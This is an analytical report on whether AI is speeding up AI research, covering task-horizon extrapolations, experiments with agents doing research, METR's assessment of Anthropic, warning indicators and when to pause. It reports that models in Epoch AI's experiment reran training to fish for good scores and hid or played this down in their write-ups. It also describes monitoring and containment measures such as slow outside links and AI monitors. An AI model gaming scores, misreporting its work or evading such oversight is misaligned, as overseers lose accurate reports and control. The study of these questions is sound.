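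The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the lengths of tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR-based estimates would predict. The comparison is rough because it infers the task lengths for METR's tests from the models' general capability scores, and because the companies and METR use different tasks. But tasks from real work are closer to what a company would have to automate.

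The table repeats the extrapolation from both starting points. The slower pace is a doubling time of about 6.5 months, which METR gave in January for its full record going back to 2019.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to a working month | Months to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tasks) | 3.6 months | 9.5 | 22 |
| 27 hours (METR's tasks) | 6.5 months | 17 | 40 |
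| 3 hours (OpenAI's work) | 3.6 months | 21 | 34 |
| 3 hours (OpenAI's work) | 6.5 months | 37 | 61 |

So AI might reach year-long tasks in under two years or in about five, depending more on whether the current pace holds than on the starting horizon. At the current pace, starting from a horizon nine times shorter adds only a year, because a ninefold difference is just over three doublings.

### What a 50% success rate leaves out

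A model with a horizon of one working year would still fail half the time on projects of that length. If b is 1 in METR's curve, the odds of success equal the horizon h divided by the task length t. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. At the current pace, going from 50% to 80% success on year-long projects would take two more doublings of the horizon, or about seven months. Going from 50% to 99% would take about two years.

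This matters little if a company can cheaply check the answers. It could put ten copies on the same project, and if their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.9%. Without a cheap way to check, the company would have ten reports and not know which to believe. It would have to pay people to find out, which would slow research to human speed again.

Extra copies also help only if failure is partly due to luck. An AI that succeeds half the time might solve any given problem on half of its attempts, or it might solve half of the problems every time and never solve the rest. METR's time horizon is the same in both cases.

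### How AI does on open-ended projects

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do a whole research project, and in both of them it failed.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human-invented method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips (GPUs) and a strong existing method to beat. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper about the human-invented method.

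Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, which Fable 5 described in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of the original result, which suggests that coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

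The other experiment had no score to beat. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded Claude's papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

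The engineering went well. The agents searched the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, although most of the study's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also similar to those the human authors started with.

The agents went wrong mostly through poor judgement. They tried their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and dropped them. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

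This is a serious problem for the argument that a year of research could fit into 12 days, because the agents had time to spare. Both used less than half of their budget for running the model, and hours before the original deadline they had finished drafts that they had identified as weak. Running such an agent 30 times as fast would at best have produced the same rejected paper in about five hours. Fitting a year of research into 12 days requires an AI whose work keeps improving over about a year of effort.

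Both experiments have limits. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders, who had already answered those questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the papers. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model. But companies have since released stronger models. The budgets were also small for a company trying to automate its research. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents now cost up to $23,000 a day, nearly eight times each agent's six-day model budget in this experiment.

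The experiments differed in how honest the agents were. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch AI's models were trying to raise a score and Kirgis's agents were not. If so, a company that gives its automated researchers numerical targets may get more misleading reports from them, which would make it harder to tell how capable those researchers are.

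### How well AI chooses experiments

AI has done much better at a narrower part of research, choosing experiments and learning from them. This skill could shorten the part of a project that faster thinking can't.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AIs propose experiments, separately from how well they code. Each AI being tested described its experiments in plain language, and a second AI, the same one throughout, wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported back. There were eight tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model on, and each allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions, and compared each AI with the best human attempt.

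The main measure is how many times less computing the AI needs than the best expert to reach the same score. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figure was 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much. Because each run used one chip and did one experiment at a time, less computing also means less waiting. In the table above, a project that spends a quarter of the year on experiments takes 100 days. Dividing its waiting time by 2.3 would cut the total to about 49 days.

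This advantage has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's settings, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes skills they didn't test, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast.

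The quality of the final results has improved far more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. Recent models mainly reach a good answer sooner, which is less useful for a long project than reaching a much better answer in the end. There is some progress on final answers too. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still found an improvement, compared with only 21% of GPT-5's.

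Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and none contained a genuinely new component. None of the human experts' solutions did either, possibly because a 40-hour limit on one chip leaves little room for invention. The strongest experts did measure how much results varied by chance and ignore any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

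AI is also learning to predict how experiments will turn out, which could let it skip some of them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They compared the models with a naive guess that the score will be the same as last time, and with the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the two. On the current trend, models would close 90% of it around October 2030. So AI may be able to do year-long tasks well before it can skip most of the experiments in them.

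### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematics offers the clearest case of AI compressing research into days. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", with the fluid reaching infinite speed, under a smooth outside force. The proof solved a Millennium Prize problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer has checked it.

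If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, as many as one person works in 440 years. This figure only measures scale, since much of the work was probably duplication and dead ends. But a company would use agents at something like this scale in an intelligence explosion, and the experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues were far smaller.

OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about how much of the research was done in the 88 hours. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Finding a promising approach was one of the hardest parts of the project. If Buckmaster is right, people had already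 done that part and the agents carried out the approach, whereas if OpenAI is right, AI did both.

People and AI later succeeded together. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the equations can blow up even with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). AI did much of the work on this proof too.

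The case disproves a general claim that AI can't do long, difficult research that calls for new ideas. It is much weaker evidence about AI research, for three reasons:

- **Checking is cheap.** Proof-checking software can test each step, so thousands of unreliable agents can still produce a reliable result. A new training method may need an expensive trial, and even then chance can make it look better than it is.
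- **There are few experiments to wait for.** Nearly all the work in a proof is thinking and calculation, so the project belongs near the top row of the first table. Most AI research belongs lower down.
- **The question was already famous.** Nobody had to decide whether it was worth asking, while AI researchers have to make that decision all the time.

Some parts of AI research resemble mathematics in having clear problems and quick tests. One example is making training software run faster without changing its output. AI could therefore start making breakthroughs in days on this kind of work while a company's broader research programme was still limited by how fast its experiments and staff could go.

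### Whether the gap between checkable and open-ended work is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, extrapolating from METR's tasks will become more and more misleading.

There is good evidence that AI is better at solving hard problems than at carrying out research projects. AI now proves famous theorems, but expert reviewers clearly rejected two papers it wrote, and METR's staff did not want to use any of the tests it designed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, says that people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

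It is less clear that the gap is growing. Naam's comparison of METR's tasks with OpenAI's suggests that it is, though only over a few months. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the AI had to work out for itself what counted as progress. This roughly halved the efficiency of both models they tested. The newer model was about eight times as efficient as the older one when both could see their scores, and more than nine times when they couldn't. With so few models and tasks this proves little, but the lag looks constant. If efficiency doubles every three months, halving it puts a model three months behind.

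AI has also progressed quickly on some messy work. When a researcher at Epoch AI earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models now average 65% on a larger collection of the group's real tasks, including planning research projects. That figure is the share of points earned on a marking scheme, so a research plan that scores 65% could still be a bad plan.

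For an intelligence explosion, the most important disagreement is about how much open-ended work AI progress requires. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect fast progress on goals that AI can measure, such as making existing systems more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress in every area. However, the growth equation measures efficiency, and a company can measure every doubling of it automatically. AI already seems to be helping in this way at Anthropic, where the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

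Epoch AI's experiment is the best evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view here. The models had a clear score to improve and plenty of computing power, but they found nothing as good as the human method. A measurable goal wasn't enough when reaching it took a new idea. If most of the ten doublings in the earlier illustration need ideas of that kind, AI that is only good at raising scores will run out of easy gains early.

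A company shouldn't take AI agents' failure at open-ended research as proof that it has plenty of time. The agents in these experiments already do the engineering, and their first ideas are reasonable. They mostly lack the judgement to persist with a good idea and abandon a bad one, and companies may be able to train for that. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the training signal. They can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because every paper it reviewed deserved rejection.

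A more direct test would give agents the same unpublished question with budgets of a day, a week and a month, and have experts grade the results without knowing how long each took. Faster thinking will gain little if the month's work is no better than the day's. If quality keeps rising with the budget, as it does for people, the 12-day calculation starts to apply. The test would have to use the company's strongest internal model and as many copies as it could run, since a poor result from a single weaker agent could be falsely reassuring.

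## Measuring how fast AI progress is speeding up now

An AI agent can pass every coding test without helping its developer improve models any faster, if slow training runs or a shortage of good ideas still limit progress. Finding out whether progress has begun to accelerate requires tracking its pace over time, then estimating how much of any change comes from AI rather than from extra chips or staff.

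The best public attempt to measure this is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it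 free use of its models. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that they have risen about 1.9 times as fast since then.

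Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Claude Mythos came out, and no other change in the rate. Adding the newest unreleased models makes a lasting change more plausible and raises the estimate above the figure of about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
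| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The benchmark data alone therefore can't support a confident claim that the pace has doubled. METR's judgement also rests on evidence it could not publish.

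METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look bigger, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the change.

A one-year average also doesn't show whether progress is still speeding up. If the pace jumped in October 2025 and then stayed constant, it is now 1.9 times the old rate. But if the pace started at the old rate and grew by the same percentage every month, an average of 1.9 means that it is now about 3.2 times the old rate and doubling every seven months. Someone planning a pause would need to know which is happening, and one year of scores from a few models provides little evidence.

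### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, without AI's contribution Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

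Most of this speedup still comes from AI helping people. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR understood AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no shortage of compute or data holding back further acceleration. This is some evidence against the view that such limits stop the feedback loop early, but it is little evidence about much higher speeds, because a chip supply that is ample at twice the old pace could be far too small at fifty times.

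If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who took no part in the assessment, works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. **From overall progress to software.** Capability grows through both better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
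2. **From software to research labour.** In a simple model where labour and compute for experiments matter equally, research effort rises with the square root of labour. Software progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. **Keeping up the new pace.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour must keep growing just to maintain it. This brings Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times.

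In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra notes that this is close to ten. But the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The calculation is more useful as a warning that a modest change in the overall pace can hide a very large change in how people work.

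### What Anthropic withheld

METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers go faster. The redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks and its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Outsiders therefore can't check the two findings that bear most directly on whether the feedback loop will strengthen.

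Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because much of it had more than one plausible interpretation and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

Anthropic's second risk report of the year, released in August, had already shown a difference between what a company knows and what it publishes. Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found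 a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The difference between an acceleration of "just under two" and "about two" matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling.

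In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the previous risk report, from February. It argued that Anthropic's survey of its staff provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions, and that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If METR's November estimate is right, such acceleration has since occurred.

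### Why code, benchmarks and progress can diverge

Companies publish several figures about their own automation, and each leaves something important open.

| Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Whether people would have written the same code anyway |
| Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 | Whether the extra code is as useful |
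| AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March | How long the other 74% takes |
| OpenAI uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company | How much faster this makes the research |

The first figure, an 80% share, means five times as much code in total if people write as much as before and AI adds the rest, but no increase if AI writes only what people would have written. For the third figure, if AI's 26% now takes no time and the other 74% takes as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. The success rates on OpenAI's own research and coding tasks, described earlier, have a similar limitation because they measure what agents can finish, not how much sooner the next model arrives.

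Still, an eightfold rise in code probably reflects some real speedup. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to it and found that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must be making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis. A developer who replied to Kwa described a team that tests product ideas much faster but finds good ones only about as often as before.

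If work other than coding were a strict bottleneck and researchers used to spend half their time on it, instant coding would let them do twice as much of everything, so their code output could only double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that more code can partly make up for less of the other work, or that people now produce a lot of code they would once have considered not worth writing.

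A rough calculation illustrates how a large increase in code output can lead to a much smaller increase in the speed of AI progress. Suppose coding and all other research work matter equally. Eight times the code then makes researchers √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If software progress depends equally on researchers and on a fixed amount of compute for experiments, it goes √2.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. If software supplies half of all progress and growing training compute supplies the other half, overall progress is (1.7 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 1.35, times as fast as before. METR's estimate that progress is twice as fast is well above this, so AI may be helping with much more than coding, or these assumptions may be too pessimistic.

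Benchmark scores may overstate progress because they mostly cover tasks that a program or another model can grade, and METR warned that the doubling might not extend to messier work. Scores can also stop registering progress once models get nearly everything right. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached that point, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Measures of efficiency can keep improving even when the best achievable score does not. For example, the compute needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%.

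### Whether the companies are exaggerating

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that seems to be accelerating appeals to investors. In a discussion on wunan's page on the forum LessWrong, one participant suspected that Anthropic's self-reported productivity gains were inflated. Another did not believe them, because METR had earlier found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

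Anthropic staff said in a survey that Mythos had made them four times more productive. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, responded in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this would radically shorten its forecasts if true. It asked Anthropic for the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. If Anthropic did not find the survey meaningful, Redwood wanted it to admit this or stop reporting such results.

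Controlled trials would be better evidence than surveys, but they have had skewed samples. METR timed developers doing some tasks with AI and others without it. METR (2026) found that its second trial was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the most active AI users as well. That trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150. Its result is therefore likely to be a lower bound on the speedup from AI, and METR expects the sampling problem to worsen as AI improves. The true speedup is probably somewhere between the trial results and the higher self-reported figures, which is a wide range.

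Readers can reasonably suspect marketing in staff surveys and code counts, which companies choose to publish and outsiders can't check. Marketing explains METR's findings less well, because METR took no money and criticised Anthropic's public report for understating the acceleration. Companies also have a reason to understate it, since they may fear that governments will intervene. The greater danger for a pause may be that a company boasts about its products while playing down the one figure that would justify a pause.

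### What people outside a company can see

Outsiders can follow released models, prices, hiring and revenue, but these measure AI progress only indirectly. Revenue growth, for example, can speed up for other reasons. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Total growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of the total, which could happen without either company growing faster than before.

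Companies may also keep the models that matter most from the public. In August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before, while most of the others were academics. Seventeen expected companies to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal or government use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on circumstances.

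The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competition, mentioned in 12 interviews. Ten people cited scarce compute, since chips serving customers can't also run research agents. But ten thought companies would need to release their models to earn revenue and attract investors. Anthropic's unreleased models show that a company can use models internally without releasing them, at least for a while.

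Most interviewees expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees were split on whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some participants through earlier ones, so the sample is not representative. The interviews are better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many hold each view.

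### Indicators that could show a change, and how late

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators for companies, governments and independent researchers to track, but warns that many would show automation only after it had happened. The right-hand column gives each indicator's estimated delay, based on how someone would have to collect the data.

| Indicator | When it would show a change |
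|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Before automation, until models reach the top score |
| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Before automation, but trials take time to organise |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | After several models have confirmed a new trend |
| Staff reports of AI use and productivity | Within weeks, but unreliably |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | As people hand over decisions |
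| How researchers spend their time | Within days or weeks, with automatic tracking |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Late, since hiring can continue until full automation |
| How the company divides its compute | Within days or weeks of a shift to research agents |
| Compute's share of research spending | At the next set of accounts |
| What AI may do without human approval | When the company changes its rules, possibly before the work changes |
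| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | No direct sign of speed |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | No direct sign of speed |
| Defects in AI-produced work | After someone finds them, possibly months later |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | After an attempt, if anyone detects it |

The last four are still useful for deciding whether a company can safely continue. For timing, the most promising indicators are probably compute use, permissions and researchers' time, because a company could update them every day. These are also sensitive. Compute use in particular would show competitors how much compute a company has and how it uses it, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments. Outsiders can estimate headcount, but it is one of the slowest indicators. Human labour may become more valuable just before full automation, so companies could still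 be hiring when progress is about to speed up sharply.

Even a complete set of indicators could miss the most important moment, when AI takes over the last research activity that still needs people, such as setting the overall direction. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that automating this last activity could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics. If every task is essential, AI that does 99% of the work can raise research effort at most 100-fold. Automating the last 1% removes that limit, but AI's measured share of the work would rise only from 99% to 100%.

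In *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, Helen Toner and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington similarly concluded that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. METR's figures are an example, because the same year of benchmark scores fits both a single jump and an ongoing acceleration.

### How far the current pace is from a crossing in days

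The ten-doubling illustration gives some sense of the distance. The table starts from the pace before October 2025 and again sets r at 1.39. The middle column uses Cotra's simple model, in which research effort rises with the square root of labour.

| Software progress compared with before | Research labour needed | Time to cross the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 times | 17.5 months |
| 3 times (the top of Cotra's range for today) | 9 times | 5.8 months |
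| 10 times | 100 times | 53 days |
| 30 times | 900 times | 18 days |
| 76 times | About 5,800 times | 7 days |

At Anthropic's current pace, AI would take about six months or more to cross the band if it entered today. It has not entered yet, since people still do essential parts of the research, and the pace would presumably be higher by the time it did. Under Forethought's definition of full automation, a company has 900 times as much research labour. In this model, that makes software progress 30 times as fast, which is close to the top of Forethought's range but still too slow to cross the band in a week.

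The figures in the labour column depend heavily on how much compute matters. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate of OpenAI's spending, a 76-fold pace requires about 440,000 times the labour. If compute accounts for one third, that pace requires about 660 times the labour, which full automation would supply. Compute for experiments is therefore as important here as it was in the discussion of limits on AI research. Anthropic has redacted METR's analysis of it.

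How soon progress could get that fast is even less certain. If the pace has reached 3.2 times the old rate and keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 76 times in a little under three years. Cotra thinks the pace could rise much faster, because better AI also speeds up researchers more. She calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, including the time to reach the band and cross it. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and that research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year.

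Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate how much AI is speeding up progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

Measurement would also have to get much faster. METR dates the change in the pace of AI progress to October 2025 but published its estimate 13 months later. Its visit to Anthropic alone took 78 days, longer than the 53 days AI would need to go from human-level to superhuman at ten times the old pace.

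## Choosing the level at which to stop

Measurements of accelerating progress can come more than a year late, so anyone who wants to pause an intelligence explosion has to choose the stopping level in advance. A lower level leaves more room for error, but a higher one gives researchers more capable AI to help make later systems safe, which is the main reason people give for waiting.

### Stopping as soon as possible

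Katja Grace, in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), argues that nobody can halt AI development at the exact moment they choose, because stopping takes time and capability keeps rising in the meantime. It is also hard to tell how dangerous the newest models are. People who wait until they are sure a model is dangerous will start organising a pause much too late.

Grace also expects one pause to make the next easier. Governments would have done it before, and the public, which she thinks dislikes AI but believes nobody can stop it, would see that it can be stopped. One reader disagreed, citing COVID-19, when many people came to resent the measures and opposition had time to organise. Another replied that pausing AI research would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown. An early pause could still backfire if nothing bad seemed to be happening, because people might decide it had been pointless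 and refuse to pause again (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*).

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that waiting also makes a pause politically harder. Dickens defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such AI would be worth so much that companies would lobby hard against a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), puts the value of automating the whole economy at around $40 trillion a year. Society would also be changing so fast that a plan made today might no longer make sense.

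Dickens adds that inspectors would struggle to catch secret projects if one person in a garage could use the latest model to do research that now takes a team of PhDs. How serious this problem is depends on how much AI research needs compute, which is unsettled. Dickens is right to worry if a better learning algorithm could make up for a lack of chips, but someone in a garage would make little progress if the research requires large experiments.

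As a counterpoint, Dickens suggests, and hopes, that if AI starts taking people's jobs, the public could demand a pause forcefully enough to outweigh the financial incentive to continue. But this depends on which jobs AI takes first. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin while most people are still employed, and the political will for a pause might develop only after the best time for one has passed.

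Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to go further than a pause. Bostrom summarises their proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. They think superintelligence would almost certainly be disastrous, so a little more safety work before building it would not be enough. They seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses help to prepare. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* argues for a long pause on the similar grounds that researchers have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable and will have very little time to find out once it exists.

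The biggest problem with stopping now is how long the pause would have to last. Safety researchers would have only today's AI to help them, and Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade. Meanwhile, chips would pile up unless governments also limited their production. The world's stock of AI chips has recently been doubling every seven months. At that rate, there would be about ten times as much AI compute after two years and about a hundred times as much after four. If the pause then collapsed, AI could go from human-level to superhuman faster than if nobody had paused.

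The AI Futures Project considers a full shutdown, called Plan S, in its scenario *AI 2040*. In the discussion of the scenario, it calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than the plan it recommends, but its main objection is that the agreement would probably break down eventually. One reader suggested also destroying the chip factories and their equipment, so that a restart would take 10 to 20 years. The reply was that this might be as good or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then have a much bigger advantage over everyone else.

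### Stopping at the level of top experts

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends, lets AI become much more capable before stopping further progress. The United States and China first agree to prevent an intelligence explosion and to inspect each other's chips. They then let capability rise gradually under a shared ceiling.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2028 or 2029 | A US president decides to seek a deal with China |
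| 2030 | The two countries have the inspection systems they need |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger AI, and both countries raise the ceiling together |
| Mid-2030s | AI reaches the level of top human experts and the countries pause |
| Around 2040 | People give well-tested AIs some powers of government, and superintelligence follows |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says the pause would last about ten years, but in the scenario it runs only from about 2035 to 2040. The end date is partly a storytelling choice. Alexander thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them that long.

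Alexander gives two reasons for stopping at this level. AI as good as top experts might still be similar enough to today's systems for today's alignment methods to mostly work. If they didn't, people could still contain it. The AIs would run in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did, and human monitors would examine anything suspicious. Alexander expects containment to work on top-expert AI if people are careful enough, but not on superintelligence.

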